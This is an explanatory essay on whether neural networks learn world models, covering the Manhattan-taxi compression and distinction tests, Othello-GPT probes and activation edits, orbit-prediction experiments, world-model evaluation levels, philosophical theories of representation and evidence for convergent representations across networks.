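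According to the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s, for any two states in an automaton with no duplicate states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. The sequence may be long. On a street with 1,000 junctions, we would need 500 moves to tell junction 500 from junction 501, so a test that checks only the next move would almost certainly miss the difference.

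Vafa and colleagues use this idea to check for two kinds of error:

- **Compression.** "East" and "east, east, west" both lead to junction 2, so the network should allow the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction.** "East" leads to junction 2 and "east, east" leads to junction 3, so the network should allow "west, west" after "east, east" but not after "east."

A network that always allows both directions has perfect compression because it treats all routes alike, but it can't distinguish any two junctions. A network that memorizes each route separately might distinguish junctions well but compress poorly, treating routes to the same junction differently. A frog with poor distinction would see two different pools as the same colour, while a frog with poor compression would see one pool as different colours depending on how it got there.

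Distinction has two scores. Recall is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the network also treats differently. Precision is the share of continuations the network treats differently that truly distinguish the two places.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top choice of next turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
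| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network is nearly perfect at telling places apart, but it fails the compression test about half the time. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, its compression score was 100%, so the errors appear only in longer continuations.

The compression test is very strict. It counts a turn as allowed if the network gives it a probability above 1%. The test samples 30 continuations after one route and fails the network if any turn in them falls below 1% after the other route. Suppose each continuation has 40 turns and each turn has a 0.1% chance of falling below the threshold for some trivial reason. The network would then fail about 70% of the time.

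The results also depend on how probable a turn must be to count as allowed. At a threshold of 0.01%, the random-walk network's compression score rises to 0.79, with distinction precision of 1.00 and recall of 0.97, which looks much more like a coherent map. Lowering the threshold to 0.0001% raises compression to 0.99 but cuts distinction recall to 0.11, because almost every turn then counts as allowed. The two shortest-path networks are bad at distinguishing places at every threshold, so the evidence against them is stronger.

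Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk network's journeys, adding a false street only when a journey required one. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When they used correct journeys with random errors added at the network's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one, which suggests that the network's own errors were not just random.

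### Othello and seating plans

Vafa and colleagues tested two existing networks that predict the next move in Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. One network was trained on championship games and the other on computer-generated games. The championship network scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the other scored 0.98 and 1.00.

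"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" tested large language models on seating puzzles. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal have three seats in a row. "Ann is in seat 2" and "Bob is two seats away from Cal" leave the same two arrangements possible, so any further statement consistent with the first is also consistent with the second. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression score was only 0.21 and its distinction recall 0.56. Qwen 1.5 (110B) had the best compression score, 0.53.

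These scores are based on the models' written answers because the researchers couldn't see every model's probabilities. A model that occasionally makes reasoning mistakes could therefore fail the compression test even if it correctly represents both statements as leaving the same arrangements possible.

### Forcing a detour

A tester can also change the conditions and see whether the network copes. Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the turn a network had chosen with a random legal one, always making sure that a valid route to the destination remained. These are the shares of journeys that were valid:

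| Chance of a forced turn at each step | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

In the 1% condition, each step has a 1% chance of a forced turn. Quanta Magazine misdescribed this as blocking 1% of the streets. The correct description makes the shortest-path network's failure more striking. Its training routes average about 40 steps, and only about a third of journeys that long would include a forced turn. Nearly a third of its journeys failed, which suggests that it rarely recovered from even one forced turn.

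The Othello networks showed the same contrast. With a 10% chance of a forced move, the network trained on championship games completed 5% of games legally, compared with 97% for the network trained on computer-generated games.

The networks that performed best had trained on the most varied sequences. A network trained only on shortest paths has no examples of how to continue after a wrong turn. Size doesn't explain the difference between the random-walk and noisy-path networks, because both have 1.5 billion parameters. However, the random-walk network also trained on about three times as many routes.

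### An accurate map and a lost driver

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue in *World Modeling in Transformers* that the random-walk network took wrong turns because it lost track of where it was, as a driver with an accurate map can. They examined its internal activity and report that the network contains a highly faithful map of Manhattan and uses it to choose turns.

They trace its errors to unfamiliar conditions. Vafa and colleagues drew their map from journeys between places a median of 32 moves apart, whereas training routes began 9 moves from their destination. The network reached its destination on 81% of the longer journeys and made an illegal move on 8.5%. Its internal signal for its current position was especially weak after at least 60 moves with at least 20 still to go. That situation accounted for 0.1% of ordinary positions but 5.4% of those in the test. Detours can also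 create it, especially when the tester forces the network to take the legal turn it considers least likely, which almost always points away from the destination.

The compression test may be measuring something similar. Beckmann and colleagues looked at 146 pairs of routes that led to the same intersection. The network failed the compression test on 94 pairs, yet the researchers could read the correct intersection from its activity after both routes in every pair. They then kept the routes the same but made the continuations longer by moving the destination further away. The compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the network still almost always had its position right at the end of both routes. If the test measured only whether the network treats the two routes as ending in the same place, longer continuations shouldn't have lowered the score so much.

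This is a good reason not to infer from a low compression score that a network's map is incoherent. But it applies to the random-walk network, which was already good at distinguishing places and coping with detours. The case against the shortest-path network, which gave nearly perfect directions but failed after a few forced turns, is still strong.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports that adding layers greatly improved performance on the taxi task, while making each layer wider hardly helped. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes a training method that brings the continuations of equivalent routes closer together but slightly lowers distinction precision. A further change to the training improved compression without lowering distinction precision.

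### From orbits to forces

A network that has learned a model of the world should be able to use it for a new task. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which let astronomers predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton then explained the orbits by a force that also applies to many other problems. According to his law, the force between two bodies is

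F = G*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. Halving the distance makes the force four times as strong.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly in systems that were not in its training data.

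Then they fine-tuned it (trained it further on a small set of new examples) to predict the force on each planet. Given the true forces for 1% of the points in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of other solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers made predictions directly from the true masses and positions, the same program found Newton's law in all five samples.

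Their more general test, the inductive bias probe, measures how a network extrapolates from a few examples. On the street with five junctions, we could label each junction 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune the network on some routes and the labels of the junctions where they end, and have it label other routes. If the network extrapolates by junction, it should give the same label to routes that end at the same junction and be able to give different labels to routes that end at different ones. Repeating this with many random labellings produces one score for respecting the state and another for distinguishing states. On both, a perfect network scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0.

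Vafa and colleagues ran this test on almost the same street, using a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It always chose legal moves but scored only 0.48 for respecting the state and 0.68 for distinguishing states. On Othello, it scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the same measures, although at least 99% of its top choices were legal. The networks were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both, which makes the boards task-equivalent for choosing a legal next move.

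Still, what the networks learned in pretraining was useful for new tasks. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them to predict which player had more pieces on the board, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. Pretraining also helped all the other types of network. The random labels are a harsher test because similar boards can have opposite labels. A network that represents every board accurately could still score lower if it tends to give similar boards similar labels.

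### Whether the network or the test was at fault

Two papers from 2026 explain the orbit result differently. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute it to the way the original network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary symbol. The symbols did not indicate which bins were adjacent, such as 3,000 and 3,001, and the network learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it would have trouble working out distances, and therefore forces.

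Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions a network could see. With 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. With only two, this was reversed. Two positions show how fast the planet is moving and in what direction, so the network needs only the force to work out the next step:

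next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions because using many positions made it less sensitive to noise. Someone judging by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the wrong network as the one that had learned about forces. But the Keplerian network's model also matches the world, since the orbits in the experiment are ellipses. Liu and colleagues speculate that the network would do worse in situations unlike its training.

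Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, blame the fine-tuning instead. They repeated the orbit experiment and could read Newton's inverse-square relation from the unchanged network, but fine-tuning destroyed much of this information. The network stopped using quantities that change during an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass. This fits the strange formulas that Vafa and colleagues found, three of which contain only a mass.

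The two explanations are hard to combine, because in one the network lacked accurate distances and in the other it had them and lost them. The network's first layer may encode positions poorly, with later layers improving the encoding. In any case, the inductive bias probe tests a network together with a way of fine-tuning it, so a poor result shows that this combination doesn't apply Newton's law to new tasks. That matters to anyone who plans to use the network in the same way, but it doesn't show that the network never encoded the relevant physics.

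### Accurate pictures and useful predictions

Robotics engineers often train an explicit world model whose predictions they can inspect. Zhu explains that some predict future observations, such as video frames, while others predict changes in a compressed internal description.

A predicted video can be accurate almost everywhere but wrong about a detail that matters for the task. In a 256-by-256-pixel image, the gap between a robot's gripper and a cup might cover 50 pixels, less than 0.1% of the picture, but it determines whether the robot can lift the cup. Getting the wall's colour wrong would affect far more pixels but probably wouldn't change any decisions.

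*How Should World Models Be Evaluated?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither accuracy nor usefulness guarantees the other. A model may generate convincing video but be poor for control, or be useful for planning without producing realistic images. The paper also reports that many models do well in open-loop tests, which start from real recordings, but much worse in closed-loop tests, where the model continues from its own predictions. Even small errors can build up. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it has only about a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without an error.

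But a model with this problem can still be useful. *Generating Critic-Guided Synthetic Experience in Latent World Models* (2026) uses a world model to produce extra training examples for a robot, rather than to plan far ahead. On three simulated manipulation tasks, this raised the average success rate by 7.1% in relative terms, compared with training on recorded data alone. A robot that had succeeded 50% of the time would now succeed about 53.6% of the time. The improvement is modest and the tasks are few, but it didn't require accurate long-range predictions.

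Video models can have the same problem as someone who has only watched barometers. If a model learns only from drivers who always brake at red lights, we don't know what it would predict if the car accelerated at one. Yu and colleagues distinguish P(future | history) from P(future | history, do(actions)), where "do" means that we choose the actions ourselves. An agent comparing possible actions needs the second kind of prediction.

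### The ladder from L0 to L7

Yu and colleagues arrange tests of world models in levels, starting with visual plausibility at L0. Tests from L0 to L3 examine the generated output, for instance whether a video looks realistic, follows instructions and seems physically possible. L4 is often the first level that involves intervention, with testers checking what the model predicts for different actions. Tests from L5 to L7 give the most direct evidence that the model is useful for making decisions. L7 tests whether an agent's policy improves when engineers use the model to optimize it.

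Their main complaint is that papers often claim more than their tests show. For example, researchers might show that people find a model's videos realistic and then present the model as a simulator for training robots. Five of the first nine benchmarks in their survey test nothing above L3. They don't object to testing video quality in models meant only to make videos.

They also want researchers to test whether agents can exploit a model's mistakes. If a driving simulator lets cars pass through thin posts, a policy that trains in it may learn to drive straight at them. The simulator might seem accurate when tested on recordings of careful drivers, who never hit posts, and the mistake might show up only when an agent starts looking for high scores.

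The ladder ranks tests by how directly they show usefulness for decisions, so a higher rung isn't always better evidence of correspondence. A value-equivalent model could do well at L7 while predicting the wrong events. An L4 test that tries several actions from the same starting point is more informative about whether a model gets the effects of actions right than an improvement in the agent's score.

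| Test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal next moves | some information about the current state | whether the system ignores most of the state |
| Compression | the same state has the same continuations, whatever the history | whether different states look alike |
| Distinction | the system keeps different states apart | whether it also splits single states |
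| Forced detours | the system tracks where unusual moves lead | which map or rules it uses |
| New task after fine-tuning | the system has, or easily learns, the structure the task needs | how much came from fine-tuning |
| Open-loop prediction | the model matches the usual dynamics | its response to unusual actions |
| Different actions from the same start (L4) | the model predicts the effects of interventions | actions the test didn't include |
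| Policy improvement (L7) | the model is useful for that task | whether its predictions are accurate |

### Small networks and current systems

The taxi, Othello and orbit results come from networks that researchers trained for a single purpose (the largest taxi network has 1.5 billion parameters). Such networks are good for experiments because the researchers know the true state at every step and can control the training data. But it is risky to generalize from them to language models trained on text about maps, games and physics.

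The language models in the seating experiment date from 2024 or earlier. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on orbits. They gave each model 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the size of the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the force at the others. Most of the predictions were poor. But the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so a model could have learned Newton's law and still failed to recognize that it applied.

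None of these studies tests a flagship language model released in 2026, and the older scores are a poor guide to such models. Newer models' success at harder tasks doesn't show that they would score well, since GPT-4 solved every complete seating puzzle and still had a low compression score. Researchers could repeat the seating test on current models, because it requires only written answers. The full inductive bias probe is harder to repeat because it requires fine-tuning a model many times, which Vafa and colleagues couldn't do with proprietary models.

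## Testing the representation inside the system

Researchers can test a network's answers to find out whether it behaves as if it had a map. To find out what it contains, they record its activations, the numbers its units take on as it processes an input. They can then train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property of the world from the activations, to check whether the activations match the world. They can also perform an intervention, which means changing the activations to check whether the network uses them.

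### A network that learned Othello

The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained to continue games of Othello with legal moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). To make a legal move, a player has to trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one of their own already on the board. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can affect squares several places away.

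The network received each game only as a list of symbols, each standing for one of the 60 squares that start empty. Nothing in the data showed that there was a board, that square A4 was next to B4, or that the discs had colours. Vafa and colleagues later tested two versions of this network, one trained on championship games and the other on 20 million games of random legal moves. The first version's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time and the second's only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

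Memorization can't explain the model's ability to choose legal moves. Li and colleagues trained another version on Othello games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. On games it had never seen, this version's top choice was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

### What a probe does

To build a probe for the square A4, a researcher goes through these steps:

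1. Run the network on many games and record the 512 activations in one of its layers after each move.
2. Use the rules to work out whether A4 was really black, white or empty at that point.
3. Train a classifier on 80% of these examples to predict the state of A4 from the activations.
4. Test the classifier on the other 20%.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. It does this once each for black, white and empty, and picks the state with the highest total. A nonlinear probe is a small network itself, so it can combine activations in more complicated ways. These are the lowest error rates that Li and colleagues found in any layer:

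| | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Even the probes for the untrained network do much better, because its random processing preserves some information about the players' moves. A linear probe's accuracy of almost 80% is therefore, by itself, very little evidence about what the trained network has learned.

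A reader of *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* made the more basic objection that any sequence of moves determines the board, so it would be surprising if the network's activity did not correlate with the board. A powerful enough probe could work out the board from the list of moves alone by playing through the game, which would show that the probe could play Othello but tell us nothing about the network.

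This is why researchers use simple probes and compare trained networks with untrained ones. The nonlinear probe did hardly any better than the linear one on the untrained network, so the probe's own computation can't explain most of its accuracy on the trained network. Training must have put the information into a form that a small classifier could extract.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

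The linear probes used by Li and colleagues failed because they had been trained to detect the wrong property, but the team concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine," "yours" or "empty," where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. In the best layer, these probes were right 99.6% of the time.

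The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe works. Suppose a network has one activation *m* that is 1 if the disc on A4 belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Another activation *p* is 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc is black when *m* and *p* are equal, so a linear probe for black would need weights *a*, *b* and *c* that make *am* + *bp* + *c* positive when they are equal and negative when they differ. Adding the inequalities for the two cases where the disc is black gives 2*c* > 0, and adding those for the two cases where it is white gives 2*c* < 0. Both can't be true, so no linear probe for black can work, although a linear probe for "mine" needs only *m*.

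A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks some information. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting our preconceptions onto the network, and give the example of a neuron whose activity equals the square of the distance between two objects. Newton's law of gravity uses this quantity, but someone expecting the neuron to represent distance could mistake it for a distorted measure of distance.

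Accuracy on single squares can also make the internal board look more accurate than it is. If errors on different squares were independent, a probe that classified 99.6% of squares correctly would get all 64 right only about 77% of the time. In fact, the errors are more common near the end of the game.

### Editing the board

A network may contain information that it doesn't use. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe can recover the board state even from an Othello network with only one layer, but only deeper networks use that information to choose moves. A researcher who relied on probes alone might have concluded that both kinds of network use it.

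Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses the representation by changing its activations. They picked a square in a game in progress and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a different colour, leaving the list of moves unchanged. Then they let the network finish its calculation and checked whether its moves were legal on the real board or on the altered one. They had to repeat the edit in several layers because later layers partly restored the original colour.

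When *N* moves were legal on the altered board, the researchers compared them with the network's top *N* choices and counted both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it left out. Each wrong move therefore counts as two errors. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12, or about one wrong move in every 17 positions. In another thousand cases, no legal game could produce the altered board, and the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. Those boards never occur in the training games, so the network couldn't have learned responses to them from those games.

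Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simpler edit:

*x*′ = *x* + α*d*

where *x* is the list of activations, *d* is the direction their probe had found for "mine," "yours" or "empty," and α sets the size of the change. Flipping a disc in this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing one left 0.02.

These edits are good evidence that the network chooses moves using something that corresponds to the board. Flipping one disc can make some moves legal and others illegal, and the network's choices changed just as the rules require. An edit that merely disrupted the network would have produced random mistakes.

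Still, an intervention can show that a system uses a state without showing what the state stands for. Suppose a biologist could make either of our frogs see green in pool 6. Both frogs would lay their eggs there, so she would learn that green causes laying, but not whether the frog's colours are in order of salinity. To learn that, she would need a task in which the order matters.

### One board, many local rules

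Neither probing nor editing shows how the network works out the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from the summer of 2024, concluded that the network probably uses many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule is, in effect, that if the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 are probably the opponent's. The rule is sometimes wrong about B4 or C4, and later layers correct the error.

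The network seems to choose moves in a similar way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. In three of the eight layers, the team found individual neurons that detected about three-quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons respond to how many moves the players have made, which is a useful clue because nobody can play in a corner in the first few moves.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search. For each neuron, they built a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the disc on a given square is "mine." In one layer, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

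Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons that, according to the trees, detect a particular pattern. In games where that pattern made a move legal, the network's probability for the move fell to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, this happened in only 0.76% of cases. These figures leave out the 16 central squares, where the effect was less specific. So the trees describe roughly what the neurons do. But in more than nine cases out of ten, the probability didn't fall that far, and Singh and colleagues accept that they are missing other mechanisms.

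The local rules explain how the network computes the Othello board, and probes can read nearly every square of the board that results. Quanta Magazine therefore goes too far in this case when it takes results like these to show that networks have rules of thumb *instead of* world models. It compares researchers looking for the board to people who look for an elephant and find only bits of snake, tree and rope. But a person could also work out a position from hundreds of local rules, and the position would be no less accurate for that.

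One commenter on the 2024 report doubts that finding local rules is evidence against a general algorithm. An ordinary program for checking legal moves is a short loop, but running it produces a long series of local checks. If the computer did all the checks at once, as a network does, an observer might see only a mass of unrelated rules. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes many of the network's rules with a single template, in which a certain number of "mine" discs lie in some direction before a "yours" disc. Filling in the number, the direction and the square turns this short description into a long list of rules.

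Another commenter points out that the network couldn't work out the board one move at a time, because that would take up to 60 steps in sequence and the network has only eight layers. Local rules may be close to the best method available to it.

The rules a network uses matter for predicting its failures. A network that approximates the board with local rules may go wrong in rare positions where several of them fail at once, while a program that applied the general rule would not. The 2024 report suggests this as a possible explanation for the 0.01% of the network's moves that were illegal, but it does not examine those mistakes.

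### When a match counts as a representation

Probes and interventions come close to a standard philosophers had already proposed. Any two things match under some description, as Newman showed, so a match alone can't make a brain state a representation of anything. Nicholas Shea argues in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that a correspondence counts as representation only if the system exploits it in a way that helps explain its success at a task. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski had similarly argued that structural representations differ from mere detectors because the correspondence is causally relevant.

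The standard example is a rat's place cells, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to be active together, so the pattern of connections between the cells corresponds to the layout of the rat's surroundings. In several models of route planning, the rat uses those connections to find a short way to its goal, and it succeeds because they match the layout.

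*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) divides Shea's requirement into two parts. *Causal sensitivity* means that the system's processing depends on the internal structure. Suppose slight differences in colour between the neurons in someone's brain happen to match something in the person's surroundings. No process in the brain responds to a neuron's colour, so the match fails this condition. *Success relevance* means that the system does better because the structure matches what it is supposed to represent. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might, by chance, correspond to distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain used the distances between patterns, their match with the asteroids wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

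In *Correspondence and Construction*, Dupre describes the resulting kind of explanation, in which we explain successful behaviour by accurate representation and unsuccessful behaviour by inaccurate representation. For example, a person succeeds in picking up a coffee cup because they have judged its distance correctly, and may knock it over if they misjudge the distance.

Othello-GPT meets this standard for much of the game. Its moves depend on its internal board, and when researchers edit that board, the network makes moves that are legal on the edited board but not in the actual game. But the board doesn't explain all of its success. Nanda and colleagues found positions, starting around the middle of the game, in which the network computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the board. These positions became more common towards the end, when few squares are empty and most of those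 are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. Editing the board late in the game still changed the network's moves as expected, so it probably uses both methods.

### The capital of Poland

The moves Othello-GPT is given completely determine the board, whereas the text that language models learn from describes the world only in part and sometimes wrongly. Researchers have nevertheless found structures in language models that resemble parts of the world. Williams describes a study in which similarities among a model's activations for colour words modestly matched similarities among the colours themselves. In another, probes could read the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from a model's activations.

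He warns that the models may be matching the statistics of colour words rather than the colours themselves. People write about turquoise and navy in similar contexts, so these statistics share some of the structure of colours. A model that matched only the statistics would also match that structure.

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages, and starts sending convincing replies. The octopus has never seen a coconut, so they think it can't know what "coconut" means.

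But the messages do depend on coconuts, because the islanders write about what they see. A language model depends on the world in the same indirect way, through the people who wrote its training text. If Poland had moved its capital to Kraków fifty years ago, writers would have said so, and a model trained on their text would name Kraków as the capital. Williams considers this kind of link and sees a serious difficulty with it, because people also write about things that are absent, past, fictional or false. The link is only as reliable as the writers are on a given topic.

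An experiment by Merullo and colleagues shows how to test what a model uses. They asked language models for the capitals of countries and found that a particular layer added a list of numbers to the activations for "Poland" shortly before the answer became "Warsaw." Adding the same list to the activations for other countries often produced the right capital too, such as Beijing for China, but had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams treats this as suggestive evidence that a model's processing is sensitive to relations between its activations.

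He proposes comparing two interventions to find out whether a model's match with the real world explains its success. Researchers could shift the model's activations towards the true pairs of countries and capitals, or towards the pairs that occur together most often, and see which helps the model more. The two can differ, since writers may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Chen and colleagues tried the first kind of intervention in 2023, using the locations of cities. When they pushed activations for cities away from the values that fitted the cities' true coordinates, the models became much worse at naming the right country. Pushing the activations closer to those values helped only a little. But they didn't do the same for word statistics, so they didn't test the rival explanation.

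The comparison also depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków tomorrow and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed to name the capital, but it has correctly predicted what people will write. Williams, following Shea, determines what counts as success from the history that produced the behaviour. A model's initial training rewards probable text, whether or not it's true. Many models then have further training in which human reviewers rate their answers, partly for honesty. He argues that giving true answers is one of a model's tasks only if it has had this further training.

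This solution is incomplete because reviewers reward answers that seem true to them. A reviewer who hadn't heard about Kraków would prefer "Warsaw." Further training gives a model another indirect link to the world, through reviewers as well as writers. It also affects whether a match between the model's internal structure and the world counts as helping the model succeed, but not whether that match exists.

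Williams concludes that models trained on text may well represent the real world, but that nobody has yet done the experiments that would settle the question. A single answer is unlikely to hold for a whole model because, as Mallory points out in *Representation in LLMs*, one model contains several kinds of representation. The numbers that stand for words in its input may be arbitrary labels, while the relations between its activations may correspond to relations between things.

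### Adequate for a purpose

Some useful representations don't seem to correspond to anything. Dupre discusses colour vision and speech perception, which many philosophers and psychologists think distort or even invent what they are supposed to represent. Both still serve us very well. If this view of them is right, accurate representation can't always explain successful behaviour.

Pragmatists conclude that representation doesn't depend on accuracy. According to Pesonen, in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, practically anything can represent anything else, as long as it is adequate for some purpose of its user. Someone at a dinner table can use a saltshaker, a pepper mill and a mug to show where three Lithuanian cities are. It would be silly to ask whether the pepper mill *really* represents Kaunas, because it does so only while the conversation lasts.

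This is a plausible account of what makes the pepper mill stand for Kaunas. But once the speaker has decided what the objects stand for, she can still arrange them wrongly. If she puts the mug on the wrong side of the saltshaker, a guest who relies on the arrangement will drive the wrong way. Her purpose determines which correspondence matters, in this case the relative positions of the cities, and the arrangement is adequate only if it gets those positions right.

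Pesonen's stronger examples are scientific models that leave out most of what they describe and add things that aren't there. The Volterra–Lotka equations, which describe how numbers of predators and prey rise and fall, are literally false of any real population, but they help people understand why those changes happen. More accuracy might make such a model worse for that purpose. These models can be adequate without being accurate, as can a value-equivalent model that predicts rewards correctly but gets events wrong.

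A very accurate model can also be inadequate for a purpose such as explanation. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) borrows an example from Douglas Hofstadter in which a huge network of dominoes tests whether a number is prime. When the network tests 641, one particular domino never falls. A model that tracked every domino could predict this perfectly, and could show that none of the domino's neighbours fell either. But it would not contain the best explanation, which is that 641 is prime.

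The pragmatist and Shea would therefore describe Othello-GPT differently. For the pragmatist, its internal board is a representation just because it is adequate for choosing legal moves. If usefulness is enough, then a state's being a representation is poor evidence that it corresponds to the world. But researchers can still use probes and edits to test whether the board is accurate, whichever account of representation they accept.

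### When separate networks agree

Some researchers argue that if separately trained networks learn similar representations, we have more reason to believe that those representations correspond to the world. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features of the board. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, extends the argument to networks trained on different kinds of data. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that the hypothesis treats images and texts as projections of the same reality.

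The main evidence for how much networks agree comes from neighbour overlap. Researchers give the same items to two networks, find each item's nearest neighbours in each network's activations, and count how many neighbours the two lists share. Suppose the items are three towns in Scotland (Aberdeen, Dundee and Perth) and three in Cornwall (Truro, Falmouth and Penzance). If both networks put each town closest to the other two in its region, their overlap for two neighbours is perfect, even if one network places Cornwall ten times too far from Scotland, or to the north of it.

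*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes this criticism in general terms. It arranges measures of agreement by how much they require, and finds that the hypothesis claims agreement of the most demanding kind while its evidence comes from one of the least demanding. Three papers from 2026 disagree about what remains:

- *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a weaker, "Aristotelian" version, in which networks converge only on which items are near each other. After a correction for chance, neighbour overlap still rises with the size of the networks, but a measure that compares all the similarities at once mostly stops rising.
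- *From Plato to Aristotle* replies that this may be a side effect of the correction. Researchers compare many pairs of layers and keep the highest score, and correcting that maximum can remove the trend. It therefore considers the question of overall agreement still open.
- *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that networks agree on relations across the whole set of items, and not just among neighbours. The agreement weakens, both locally and overall, as the test requires the distances themselves to match.

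In the example of the towns, networks might all represent Perth as the Scottish town closest to Cornwall but place it at different distances.

Even perfect agreement between networks wouldn't show that they match the world. Suppose two frog populations evolve separately and use their colours only to choose where to lay their eggs. Selection could give both populations the payoff-tuned encoding. If each had paired the six pools at random, they would have had only a 1 in 15 chance of choosing the same pairs, so their agreement is good evidence of a cause other than luck. But that cause is their shared task, and both populations still confuse the freshest water with the saltiest.

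*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes two explanations of convergence that don't require a shared picture of reality. The usual training method may favour simple representations whatever the data, in which case networks could agree because they share that bias. Or networks with more tasks may have fewer ways to differ, because fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for one. As with the frogs, this second explanation supports realism only about distinctions that at least one task requires.

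Networks can also agree because they share data. Yuan and Søgaard's seven models all learned Othello from sequences of moves in the same game, so we can't tell whether they agree because of the game or because of the data. Agreement between a network trained on photographs and one trained on text looks more impressive, but people chose what to photograph and what to write about. Both networks might put zebras closer to lions than to horses because people tend to photograph and describe zebras and lions together. That would match where the animals live but not how they are related. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the networks converge to. It adds that the result also depends on the data researchers use to compare the networks.

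A stricter test is whether one network can use another's representations. In model stitching, researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and check whether the combination still works. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) recommends this alongside neighbour overlap, and extends the hypothesis to networks that predict the results of actions. If stitching works, the later layers can use what the early layers provide, which is closer to Shea's standard than a similarity score is, but both networks could still have learned the same mistake.

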